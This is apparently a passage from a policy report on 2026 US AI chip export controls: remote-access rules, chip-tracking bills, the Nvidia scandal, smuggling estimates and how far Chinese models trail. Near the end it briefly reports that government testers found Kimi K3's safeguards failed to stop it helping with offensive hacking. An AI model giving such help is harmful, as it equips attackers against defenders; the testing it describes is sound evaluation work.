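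BIS issued its interim rule on remote access on November 16, before Congress had acted on rented chips. According to Eastland, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed it to do so. The limit of 12 million TPP that triggers a licence equals only about 330 B200s. The rule matters most in countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese companies had been renting chips to train AI models. A few days before the rule, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were trying to rent more capacity abroad before any new limits arrived.

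A future BIS could withdraw the rule as easily as the current one issued it, and the rule covers chip rentals only indirectly, through the supply and use of the chips. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce require licenses for remote access itself whenever the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This would give Commerce clear authority over a business that it had earlier said was outside its regulations.

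### How can anyone tell where a chip is?

The Chip Security Act covers chips that leave the United States legally and then disappear. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, also offered his bill as an amendment in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require that every data center AI chip sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted it. Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different countries and buyers, including timed signals, audits and sworn reports.

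The first method relies on the speed of light. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back:

greatest possible distance = (response time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

Say a buyer in Johor, Malaysia, has promised to keep its chips there, and the landmark server is across the strait in Singapore. A chip that replies within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres from the server. A chip moved to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a distant chip can't appear to be nearby. Cable detours and network equipment add delay, so even a chip that hasn't moved looks farther away than it is.

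Location checks are weakest at proving which chip replied. Each chip has to sign its answer with a secret key stored inside it, and if a smuggler extracts the key, an ordinary computer in Johor can answer for a chip in Shenzhen. The checks are also too imprecise to settle some cases near a border, since a 3-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi only places a chip within 300 kilometres, which includes part of southern China. A smuggler can also leave the chip disconnected. That would look suspicious, and Huizenga's text would allow Commerce to make companies report chips that fail their checks. But the chip would keep working, because the text doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, and it rules out making anyone change the hardware for location checks.

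Software reports are cheaper. A program in the data center records which chips are running and where, and sends the data to the manufacturer. But the operator controls the machines, so a dishonest one can tamper with the program or feed it false data unless the chip itself signs the report.

Inspection requires no special feature in the chip. An auditor visits, counts the servers and compares serial numbers with the sales records. But an operator can move servers between visits, and BIS has few people to send. Huizenga's text would also accept periodic statements from American companies, and others that Commerce considers reliable, that all their chips are accounted for. This would be convenient for Microsoft and Amazon, which keep control of their chips abroad.

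None of these methods would catch a Chinese company renting chips that stay in Johor. They also do little about chips that have already reached China, because the requirement applies when a chip is exported or transferred.

Eastland reports that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. They were partly right that it was untested. The physics is simple, and the diffusion rule had already listed signal timing as a way for data centers to prove where their chips were, but nobody had shown that it would work on a large scale against smugglers who own the hardware and can open it. The bill allows for this uncertainty. It would require Commerce to use methods that are feasible when the law takes effect and to study how much it would cost to defeat them. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they hurt American companies badly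 enough.

It is now harder to argue that tracking chips is "infeasible". On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. The requirement covers the kind of customer that had got Nvidia into trouble, but it leaves out many other buyers, and Nvidia could relax it because it is a company policy. The Act would make tracking a legal requirement and apply it to AMD as well.

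Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every exported AI chip. Haydn Belfield had proposed a registry of chip owners as the first step towards international safety rules, so safety advocates would gain something even if the hawks did not intend it. But Belfield's registry would cover every advanced chip, while the bill exempts chips inside the United States, where developers train the most capable models.

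### From January to October

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42–2 in the same month that BIS published the H200 rule. According to Lawfare, a Republican committee chairman led the bill and the national security establishment praised it, while David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, criticised it and conservative influencers attacked it.

The bills then followed much the same path as the GAIN AI Act. Mast and Huizenga offered their texts as amendments to the House defence bill, but the House passed a version with nothing comparable. In July the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee put all three into a manager's amendment, a package of changes that the people in charge of a bill propose together. There was significant opposition in the tech industry, according to the report that Banks's office reposted, and the administration hadn't publicly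 taken a position. China's government denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The Senate bill was stuck. Democrats voted on July 14 against opening debate because they opposed its cost and the war with Iran. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version passed by the full House with one that had only cleared a Senate committee. Formally, the chip bills were no closer to becoming law than the GAIN AI Act had been a year earlier.

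But Banks had learned from that defeat. In his July announcement, he presented the AI OVERWATCH Act as putting Trump's own restrictions into law and claimed that the H200 rule had adopted the core of the GAIN AI Act. Trump had repeatedly said that China shouldn't have Blackwell chips, so the White House would have contradicted its own stated policy by fighting an 18-month ban on selling them.

By November, officials had added provisions against Chinese use of overseas data centers to the AI OVERWATCH Act and had given technical advice on the MATCH Act, but had endorsed neither bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

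### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, was a major Nvidia customer. American officials suspect it of helping China obtain restricted AI chips. The *New York Times* reported on October 29, 2026, that American intelligence officials believe Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who was close to Jensen Huang, was an asset for China. China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded. On November 8, Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang. He has said he never believed she was a spy.

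The government's handling of Megaspeed mattered more for export policy. Lau and colleagues summarise further *Times* reporting that Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List on November 23, more than a year after the dispute over H20 sales began and made diversion a political issue.

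Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, as Nvidia's board reportedly prepared to remove him, and the company lost about $1 trillion in market value within days. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to take him back, and they reinstated him on November 23. This gave the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, a new reason to call for action on chip exports. Five other Democratic senators asked why the president had intervened.

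Mast published the licensing records on November 19, while legislators were asking whether the government was supervising Nvidia at all. The records did not concern Alice Huang, but they showed that BIS had approved large sales to companies on the Pentagon's list. The *Times* had already found that some of the approved buyers and server assemblers had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of the Chinese military.

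### Two days of testimony

Huang answered lawmakers' questions behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours on December 1. NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them. According to Meeks, he accepted that some chips had reached China anyway. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article, points out that not knowing may not protect the company, because export law treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as a form of knowledge. Investigators will therefore ask what Nvidia chose not to find out.

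Gregory Allen, who now runs a technology analysis firm, told NPR that he spoke to Nvidia's export control executives in 2025. He said they assured him that they took compliance seriously but admitted that they hadn't read news reports describing how smugglers could get around their safeguards. He called Nvidia's efforts "embarrassing". This is his account of a private conversation, and carelessness wouldn't prove that the company knew about any particular diversion.

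At the public hearing on December 3, Warren accused Huang of lying earlier about what he knew. Huang said that the most advanced chips should go to American companies, which was roughly the purpose of the GAIN AI Act. When Banks reminded him that he had called that bill detrimental to the United States, Huang said he didn't remember the remark and didn't know the details of the bill.

### Where the defence bill stands

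People Eastland spoke to said that, as of December 4, House and Senate leaders and Scott had approved attaching the three bills to the final defence package with minimal changes. Negotiators expected to release the text within days. Both chambers still have to pass the package and Trump has to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The White House doesn't appear to have objected, although the bills had just passed the stage when an administration usually lobbies for last changes, and when the GAIN AI Act failed. Opposition came from outside the administration. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, urged legislators in November to leave out anything that would harm the AI chip industry. Trump has supported Huang throughout and could still object, but to stop the chip provisions he would have to veto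 military pay and weapons programmes too.

### Who turned Congress?

Congress and the administration were both moving toward stricter limits before the scandal, so it didn't create the policy. Security hawks wrote the bills and won the committee votes months before anyone outside the government had heard of Alice Huang. Nvidia warned in July that limits of the kind BIS adopted in November could have "a material impact on our business", which suggests that they were already under discussion.

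The hawks had earlier got the GAIN AI Act into a Senate bill, but it died in private talks between congressional leaders. In 2026 those leaders had changed sides. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, said on November 12 that he favoured limits and saw a "developing consensus". The scandal best explains his timing, since he spoke on the day Huang resigned. It also deprived Nvidia of its best advocate, whose meetings with Trump and senators had been a large part of the company's influence. Few Republicans wanted to be seen doing Huang a favour in November.

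The Democratic victory of November 3 also mattered, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the scandal, which came within days of it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker in January, promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the final bill. Republican leaders could pass them before January, with an 18-month limit and language that the White House had helped to write, or leave the subject to a Democratic majority with subpoena power. The election explains why they wanted to act in December, but not the support of Republicans like Mast and Banks, who had backed the limits since the start of the year.

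Nvidia changed its position last, after Johnson and Jeffries had both backed the restrictions. On November 30 it announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement and signalled that it might support limits on exports to American adversaries. It was giving up less than it would have a year earlier, because Beijing had kept most H200s out of the mainland and Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. The company's main argument is still that shutting it out of China gives Huawei a protected market. The scandal does not weaken that argument, but Congress stopped listening to the people making it.

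Safety groups had less to do with the outcome than in 2025, although some of their earlier work had helped. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank funded by safety donors, proposed checking chip locations by response time in a 2024 paper. American Compass, which had campaigned for the GAIN AI Act alongside Americans for Responsible Innovation, backed the new bills too. But Eastland, Reuters, and Lau and colleagues name no safety group among those pushing the bills through in their accounts of the November talks, and the published texts do not require chip buyers to test their models.

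The main safety proposals in Congress that month were about models. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill to set federal safety standards for powerful models. Politico reported that her version would add audits for companies whose AI systems help build new ones with little human involvement. Her rewrite was separate from the defence bill, and the Republican who had introduced the act with her hadn't agreed to the changes.

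## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

China almost certainly has fewer advanced chips than it would have without the controls. Its best models still trail American ones by only months, and nobody knows how large the gap would otherwise have been. The effect on China's own chip industry is mixed. Huawei gained customers who could no longer buy from Nvidia, but it can't get enough memory or good enough manufacturing to supply them.

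### China's share of the world's AI chips

The best recent estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, used customs records to work out where chips went. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used a different dataset and put the shares at about 75% and 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese totals as lower bounds, because researchers can count only the systems they can verify.

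Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's processing performance by that of Nvidia's H100. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling, imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of roughly 22 million worldwide.

Epoch AI's H100-equivalent unit undervalues the H20, whose strength is its memory bandwidth. Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or nearly 1.5 million chips, before the April 2025 ban. Epoch AI counts these as only 220,000 H100-equivalents, but by memory bandwidth they would equal about 1.75 million H100s. China is therefore probably better supplied for running models than for training them.

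### How far behind is Huawei?

David Feith told the Senate in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He cites McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which put the gap at about five times in December 2025 and forecast 17 times for late 2027. Epoch AI put it at nearly seven times in September 2026. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, half that of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 54,000.

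So Feith's range is about right, though eight is a little high. The forecast of 17 is less certain. McGuire and Epoch AI both took it from the companies' published plans, and Epoch AI mentions reports that Nvidia's densest next-generation racks have been delayed to 2028.

The gap has grown partly because Huawei's 2026 chip is weaker than its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's Ascend chips, in breach of the controls. Huawei now has to rely much more on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, whose older process produces a higher share of defective chips as chip size increases. This is probably why Huawei shrank the silicon from two pieces of about 665 square millimetres to two of about 400.

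Epoch AI guesses that the best version of the Ascend 950 will cost about $20,000, against $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, Nvidia's advantage in processing per dollar falls to 3.4 times, and the two chips tie on memory bandwidth per dollar. Nvidia's better software probably widens the gap in practice.

Huawei can't make up for its weaker chips by producing more of them. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would therefore provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Huawei's largest known AI data center, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

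The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Half of Huawei's chips this year will use slower, ordinary memory. Most of the rest will use the remaining foreign HBM, and only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM.

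If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply to it that year, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

*Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, makes the very different forecast that China's AI processors will stop depending on foreign suppliers in 2027 or 2028. It estimates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from these processors grew almost fourteenfold between late 2023 and late 2025, to $4.73 billion. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Financial Times report that Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in all of 2025. If both figures were right, Huawei would have earned nearly two thirds of its AI chip revenue for the year in the last quarter. Revenue is also a poor measure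 of computing power when customers have no better chip to buy.

Epoch AI's forecast is more convincing because it tracks the memory and silicon Huawei would need. Still, Americans have underestimated Huawei before. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025. That is four times the maximum Jeffrey Kessler had given Congress and the same as in McGuire's most aggressive scenario. Much of the difference came from foreign silicon and memory, which estimates of Chinese factories' output leave out.

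### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

Jensen Huang said for years that there was no evidence of chip diversion. Kessler told legislators that diversion is "a fact," Quartz reports. The disagreement now is over how much diversion occurs.

| Estimate | Period | Amount | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips (20,000 to 800,000) | Number of sellers in China multiplied by sales per seller |
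| Financial Times | April to July 2025 | Over $1 billion of chips | Investigation of the Chinese black market |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) | Projection from the CNAS estimate |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Average of two models, one of supply and one of resale |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 2024 and 2025 | Over $3 billion of chips through Malaysia | Mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian trade records |

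CNAS researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. According to CNAS (2025), the sellers' stock figures implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but the data are patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers have good reason to exaggerate their stock, and several may advertise the same chips.

Epoch AI tried to get around this by estimating the same quantity in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total to account for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of 530,000. It then estimated sales inside China, much as CNAS had, and got 700,000. The two ranges overlap, which is reassuring, but both are very wide.

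Most of that width comes from a guess about how much smuggling gets noticed. Epoch AI's median guess is 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also make up almost 90% of the alleged diversion, one involving Megaspeed and the other involving Supermicro, an American server maker. In March 2026, prosecutors indicted Supermicro's co-founder and others over an alleged scheme to sell $2.5 billion of servers to a company that sent them on to China. Prosecutors say that most of the servers went to China but specify only $510 million worth. If the courts reject the larger claim, Epoch AI will have to lower its estimate.

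The Supermicro case would be the largest export control case in American history, according to Feith. Cases that have ended in convictions are far smaller, and one defendant's plea deal covers 1,776 H100s. Allen, the analyst who criticised Nvidia's compliance staff, told Congress that some smugglers had also made inspections less useful by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China and putting them on other servers for inspectors to find.

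Trade records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such mismatches can have legitimate causes, since importing countries often record where goods were made and exporting countries where they were sent. But a gap this large, on a route that prosecutors had already named, fits the other evidence.

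Smugglers supplied about a third of the compute in China by Epoch AI's median estimate, and most of it at the top of Epoch's range. Smuggling on this scale weakens the controls, but it also suggests that they limit what Chinese buyers can get legally. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when the United States closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell the H800. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which few buyers would pay if they could get enough chips legally.

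### Chips that never enter China

These totals leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. American law mostly allowed such rentals until the November 2026 rule, so there are no prosecutions or seizures from which to estimate their scale.

Some companies may have bought chips abroad as well. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025, it also stopped enforcing older restrictions that the rule had absorbed. Feith says this apparently let the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy servers full of Blackwell chips in places like Malaysia, until BIS announced on May 31, 2026 that the subsidiaries needed a licence. McGuire had written five months earlier that there was no evidence that a Chinese company owned and ran any large AI data center outside China. Both may be right, since a subsidiary can put its servers in another company's data center.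 Either way, Chinese developers use more compute than China contains, by an unknown amount.

### How far do Chinese models trail?

Several groups have measured the gap in months. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

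This compares open models with closed ones, which is close to comparing China with the United States because Chinese companies make most of the leading open models. In the same data, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from that November, scored 153.5. That puts Kimi five to eight months behind, though the uncertainty in each score is larger than the differences between the scores.

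In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of AI models. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jump in ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made that April.

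The next test supported the warning. AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, on 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was the best open model so far but well behind the leading American ones.

Public tests may also overstate the abilities of Chinese models, because developers can tune a model to a test they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, which would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to nearly eight. But the paper cautions that private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts, whose setups can make the models perform worse.

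The difference may matter less for ordinary work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged in August that Kimi K3 and the newer GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

### What does DeepSeek's efficiency show?

DeepSeek alarmed American investors in January 2025 with a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. The company said it had trained the underlying model, V3, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, using about $5.6 million of computing time.

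The achievement shows that a developer with good engineers can get near the frontier with far less compute than the leaders use. Later models support this. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, and that OpenAI used about 11 times as many to train GPT-5, which scored slightly higher. Epoch AI calls the GPT-5 figure speculative.

DeepSeek's success is much weaker evidence about whether the controls work. The company used the H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits of the 2022 rule, so DeepSeek's result doesn't show how a company would fare under the stricter 2023 rule. The $5.6 million figure also left out the cost of the chips, the staff and the experiments before the final run. And DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them with far more chips.

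Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5. Following is cheaper than leading because algorithms improve in the meantime and a follower can train its model on a leader's answers, a practice known as distillation. Feith calls distillation mass theft and says Chinese developers do it at scale. To the extent he is right, they keep up partly by using models that other companies trained on American chips, so a short gap is weak evidence of what they could do alone.

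DeepSeek's later experience is better evidence of a shortage. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also says that Huawei's chips delayed the model, and that DeepSeek was still serving most of its users on Western hardware.

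Chinese executives complain about the shortage too. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has called the controls his company's greatest challenge, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. McGuire notes that DeepSeek again named compute as its main constraint in a technical paper in December 2025, and Feith cites similar statements from Alibaba and Tencent. These companies may exaggerate the shortage because they want the controls lifted, but their government would rather hear about self-reliance. A better objection is that American developers also say they are short of chips. The complaints show that Chinese companies want more compute, but not how much of the shortage the controls caused.

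### Did the controls build up Huawei?

Critics argue that the United States created its own competitor. It cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019, and in 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, which Brookings' *Ball game's over* presents as proof that the company had recovered. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) predicts a similar outcome for AI chips. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* says Huawei's own executives acknowledge how much American policy helped them. According to the Financial Times report, Huawei was on course to take the largest share of China's AI chip market in 2026, with sales up 60% to $12 billion.

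Feith replies that China also came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric cars and drones without comparable American controls pushing it to. He is right that Beijing wanted its own chips long before 2022, but the controls may still have affected how quickly Chinese companies switched. An Alibaba engineer who could buy H100s had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software, whatever the government wanted.

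In the short run, extra customers do little for Huawei, which already can't make enough chips to meet demand. American and allied controls restrict the memory and manufacturing its output depends on. This is why some critics of the chip controls support the controls on chipmaking tools. *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, says that blanket chip restrictions are hastening China's rise but praises the Biden administration for getting Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking tools.

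The argument that the controls backfire is strongest on software, because Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia could help Huawei improve its own. Nvidia built much of its advantage by working with American developers in this way. Epoch AI takes the possibility seriously but says the process is at an early stage, since Huawei's software remains years behind and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can. Better software would probably help Huawei most after 2028, when Epoch AI expects memory to hold it back less.

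### What would have happened without the controls?

Supporters of the controls can say that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia this year, and sceptics can say that Chinese models are about four months behind. Both can be true, because a developer needs only one large cluster to train a good model, while a country needs millions of chips to use AI across its economy. Neither figure shows how much of this the controls caused.

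McGuire says that China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. As a rough comparison, if China had received that share of the world's AI compute since then, it would have at least twice as much as it does. But American companies began spending much more on AI after ChatGPT came out, so China's share would probably have fallen anyway. American cloud companies now invest seven times as much in AI data centers as Chinese ones. A seventh of America's 72% share of compute is about 10%, the same as China's share.

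McGuire thinks Chinese companies invest so little mainly because they can't buy the chips. Low revenue may also limit their investment, since Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. High black-market prices suggest McGuire is at least partly right. The controls may therefore have deprived China of anything from a modest amount of compute to more than half of what it would have had.

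The effect on Chinese models is even harder to judge, because every tightening came late or with gaps. Chinese companies bought H800s for several months in 2023 and H20s from 2024 until April 2025, and they stockpiled memory before it was banned. A chip bought in 2023 can still train models in 2026, so the effects of the strictest rules should only be showing up now, as the stockpiles run out.

But the rules have since changed again. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that loosening the controls cuts the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54, a reduction that matches the H200's performance advantage over the H20. By May 2026, BIS had approved sales of nearly 880,000 H200s and similar chips, which would provide about as much compute as Huawei will produce all year. Buying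 them all would have roughly doubled the supply China gets from Huawei alone, but Beijing turned most of them away. Some of the shortage that American officials credit to their controls therefore now results from Beijing's decision, though McGuire thinks Beijing refused the H20 only to bargain for something better.

The controls have probably slowed the development of Chinese models, since DeepSeek lost time on Huawei's chips that it wouldn't have lost with enough Nvidia chips. A delay of some months is plausible, but a delay of years is hard to reconcile with the test results unless Chinese developers would otherwise have been well ahead of American ones.

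### What matters to each side of the alliance?

Security hawks care most about China's total compute, because a government needs a lot of it to watch a whole population or run AI throughout its armed forces, as does a company competing for customers abroad. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* calls the chip shortage the most significant threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The controls do much less against narrow military projects, which may need only a few hundred chips. Feith cites a Reuters report that two Chinese universities close to the military bought Supermicro servers even though both were on the Entity List.

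Safety advocates care more about the gap in months than the number of chips. AISI describes the gap as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with today's most dangerous hacking skills. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping the testers with offensive hacking. According to AISI's July figures, the controls leave defenders four to seven months, and a country with 10% of the world's compute can still release a model with those skills to everyone.

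The forecasts for Huawei also matter to safety advocates because Belfield and O'Keefe propose offering China chips in return for safety rules. If Epoch AI is right, that offer will keep its value until at least 2030, provided that Beijing still wants the chips.

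## Do the controls reduce the risk from AI or speed up the race?

Some of the people who worry most about advanced AI think the chip controls make it more dangerous. They accept that the controls leave China with fewer chips, but they think a lead of a few months over China is worth little if it prevents a global agreement to slow down. Others with the same worries think nobody in America would dare to slow down without that lead.

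The two sides mostly disagree about how governments and companies will behave, and the events of 2026 tested several of their predictions.

### The case against the controls

The argument has four premises:

1. China's leaders see the controls as an attempt to hold their country back.
2. This makes them less willing to agree to limits on AI.
3. It also pushes them to build a chip industry that the United States can neither cut off nor inspect.
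4. In America, the belief that the country must win an AI race helps companies and politicians defeat safety rules.

If all four are true, the controls leave two countries racing under weaker rules, with less chance of a treaty.

There is plenty of evidence of Chinese resentment. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower AI development and tighter limits on China. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt "to curb China's AI development", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) relays a *Global Times* interview with Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator. He found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation on pacing AI while trying to widen the American lead over China. Sputnik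 is Russian state media, but that doesn't affect whether Xiang's objection is sound.

In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who wrote that he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". He blamed competition between developers, not the chip controls. He also distrusted Anthropic so much that he wanted to supply the most advanced AI to everyone, openly and cheaply. He is only one engineer, but if others reason as he does, fear of an American monopoly will lead to more open models, which developers cannot recall once released.

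The second premise depends on what an agreement would look like. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If both countries agreed to stop at their current level, the freeze would lock in the existing gap. The wider the controls had made that gap, the worse the freeze would look to Beijing, and the more Washington would give up if it let China catch up first.

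The Cold War suggests that governments can sometimes overcome this obstacle. The CoCom restrictions on technology exports to the Soviet bloc were in force when the superpowers signed their first limits on missiles in 1972 and when they agreed in 1987 to scrap a whole class of them. The superpowers had also signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. But the limits on missile numbers came only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, and a cap on AI would resemble those limits more than a test ban.

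The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026. The foreign share would fall from 34% to 21% in a year. The controls explain only part of the shift, because Beijing wanted domestically made chips anyway.

### A dilemma about timing

The dispute over the H200 sales also produced a dilemma aimed at effective altruists and others who opposed the sales because they fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

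If superintelligence may arrive soon, the right response is an international pause, and rivalry between the United States and China is the main obstacle to one. Hostile acts such as the export controls make a pause less likely. The controls therefore make sense only for someone who is very confident that superintelligence would turn out well if Americans built it, and much less confident that it would if Chinese developers did.

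Even if advanced AI is a century away, the controls affect the risk of war. Governments usually reserve severe trade restrictions for outcasts such as Russia, and the fear of becoming an outcast discourages countries from starting wars. The United States imposed such a restriction on China while otherwise treating it as a normal trading partner, which gave Beijing less to lose by starting a war.

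The first half of the argument is stronger, but supporters don't need to believe as much as it implies. Someone who thinks any superintelligence built in a hurry would be disastrous can still want the controls if they delay one of the racers and leave more time to arrange a pause. That person has to believe the delay is worth more than the lost goodwill, which is a factual question. The second half doesn't account for how blurred the line already was. The United States had refused to sell China weapons since 1989, and during the Cold War it restricted computer sales to the Soviet Union while negotiating with it.

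The dilemma also leaves out the decades in between, but considering them doesn't strengthen the case for the controls. By then China would probably have good chips of its own and would still remember the embargo.

### Does talk of a race defeat safety rules at home?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. One of its examples is a proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without the ban, which didn't become law.

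Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that even if there is a race, deregulation would not win it. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that a lead gained by cutting safety rules wouldn't last. He also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that unregulated models would give adversaries better tools for propaganda and, later, for biological weapons.

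If leads vanish that quickly, though, safety advocates have the same problem as deregulators, because they can't use a lead to make time for caution once it is gone. An advantage in compute should last longer than one in test scores, because a rival can't copy chips.

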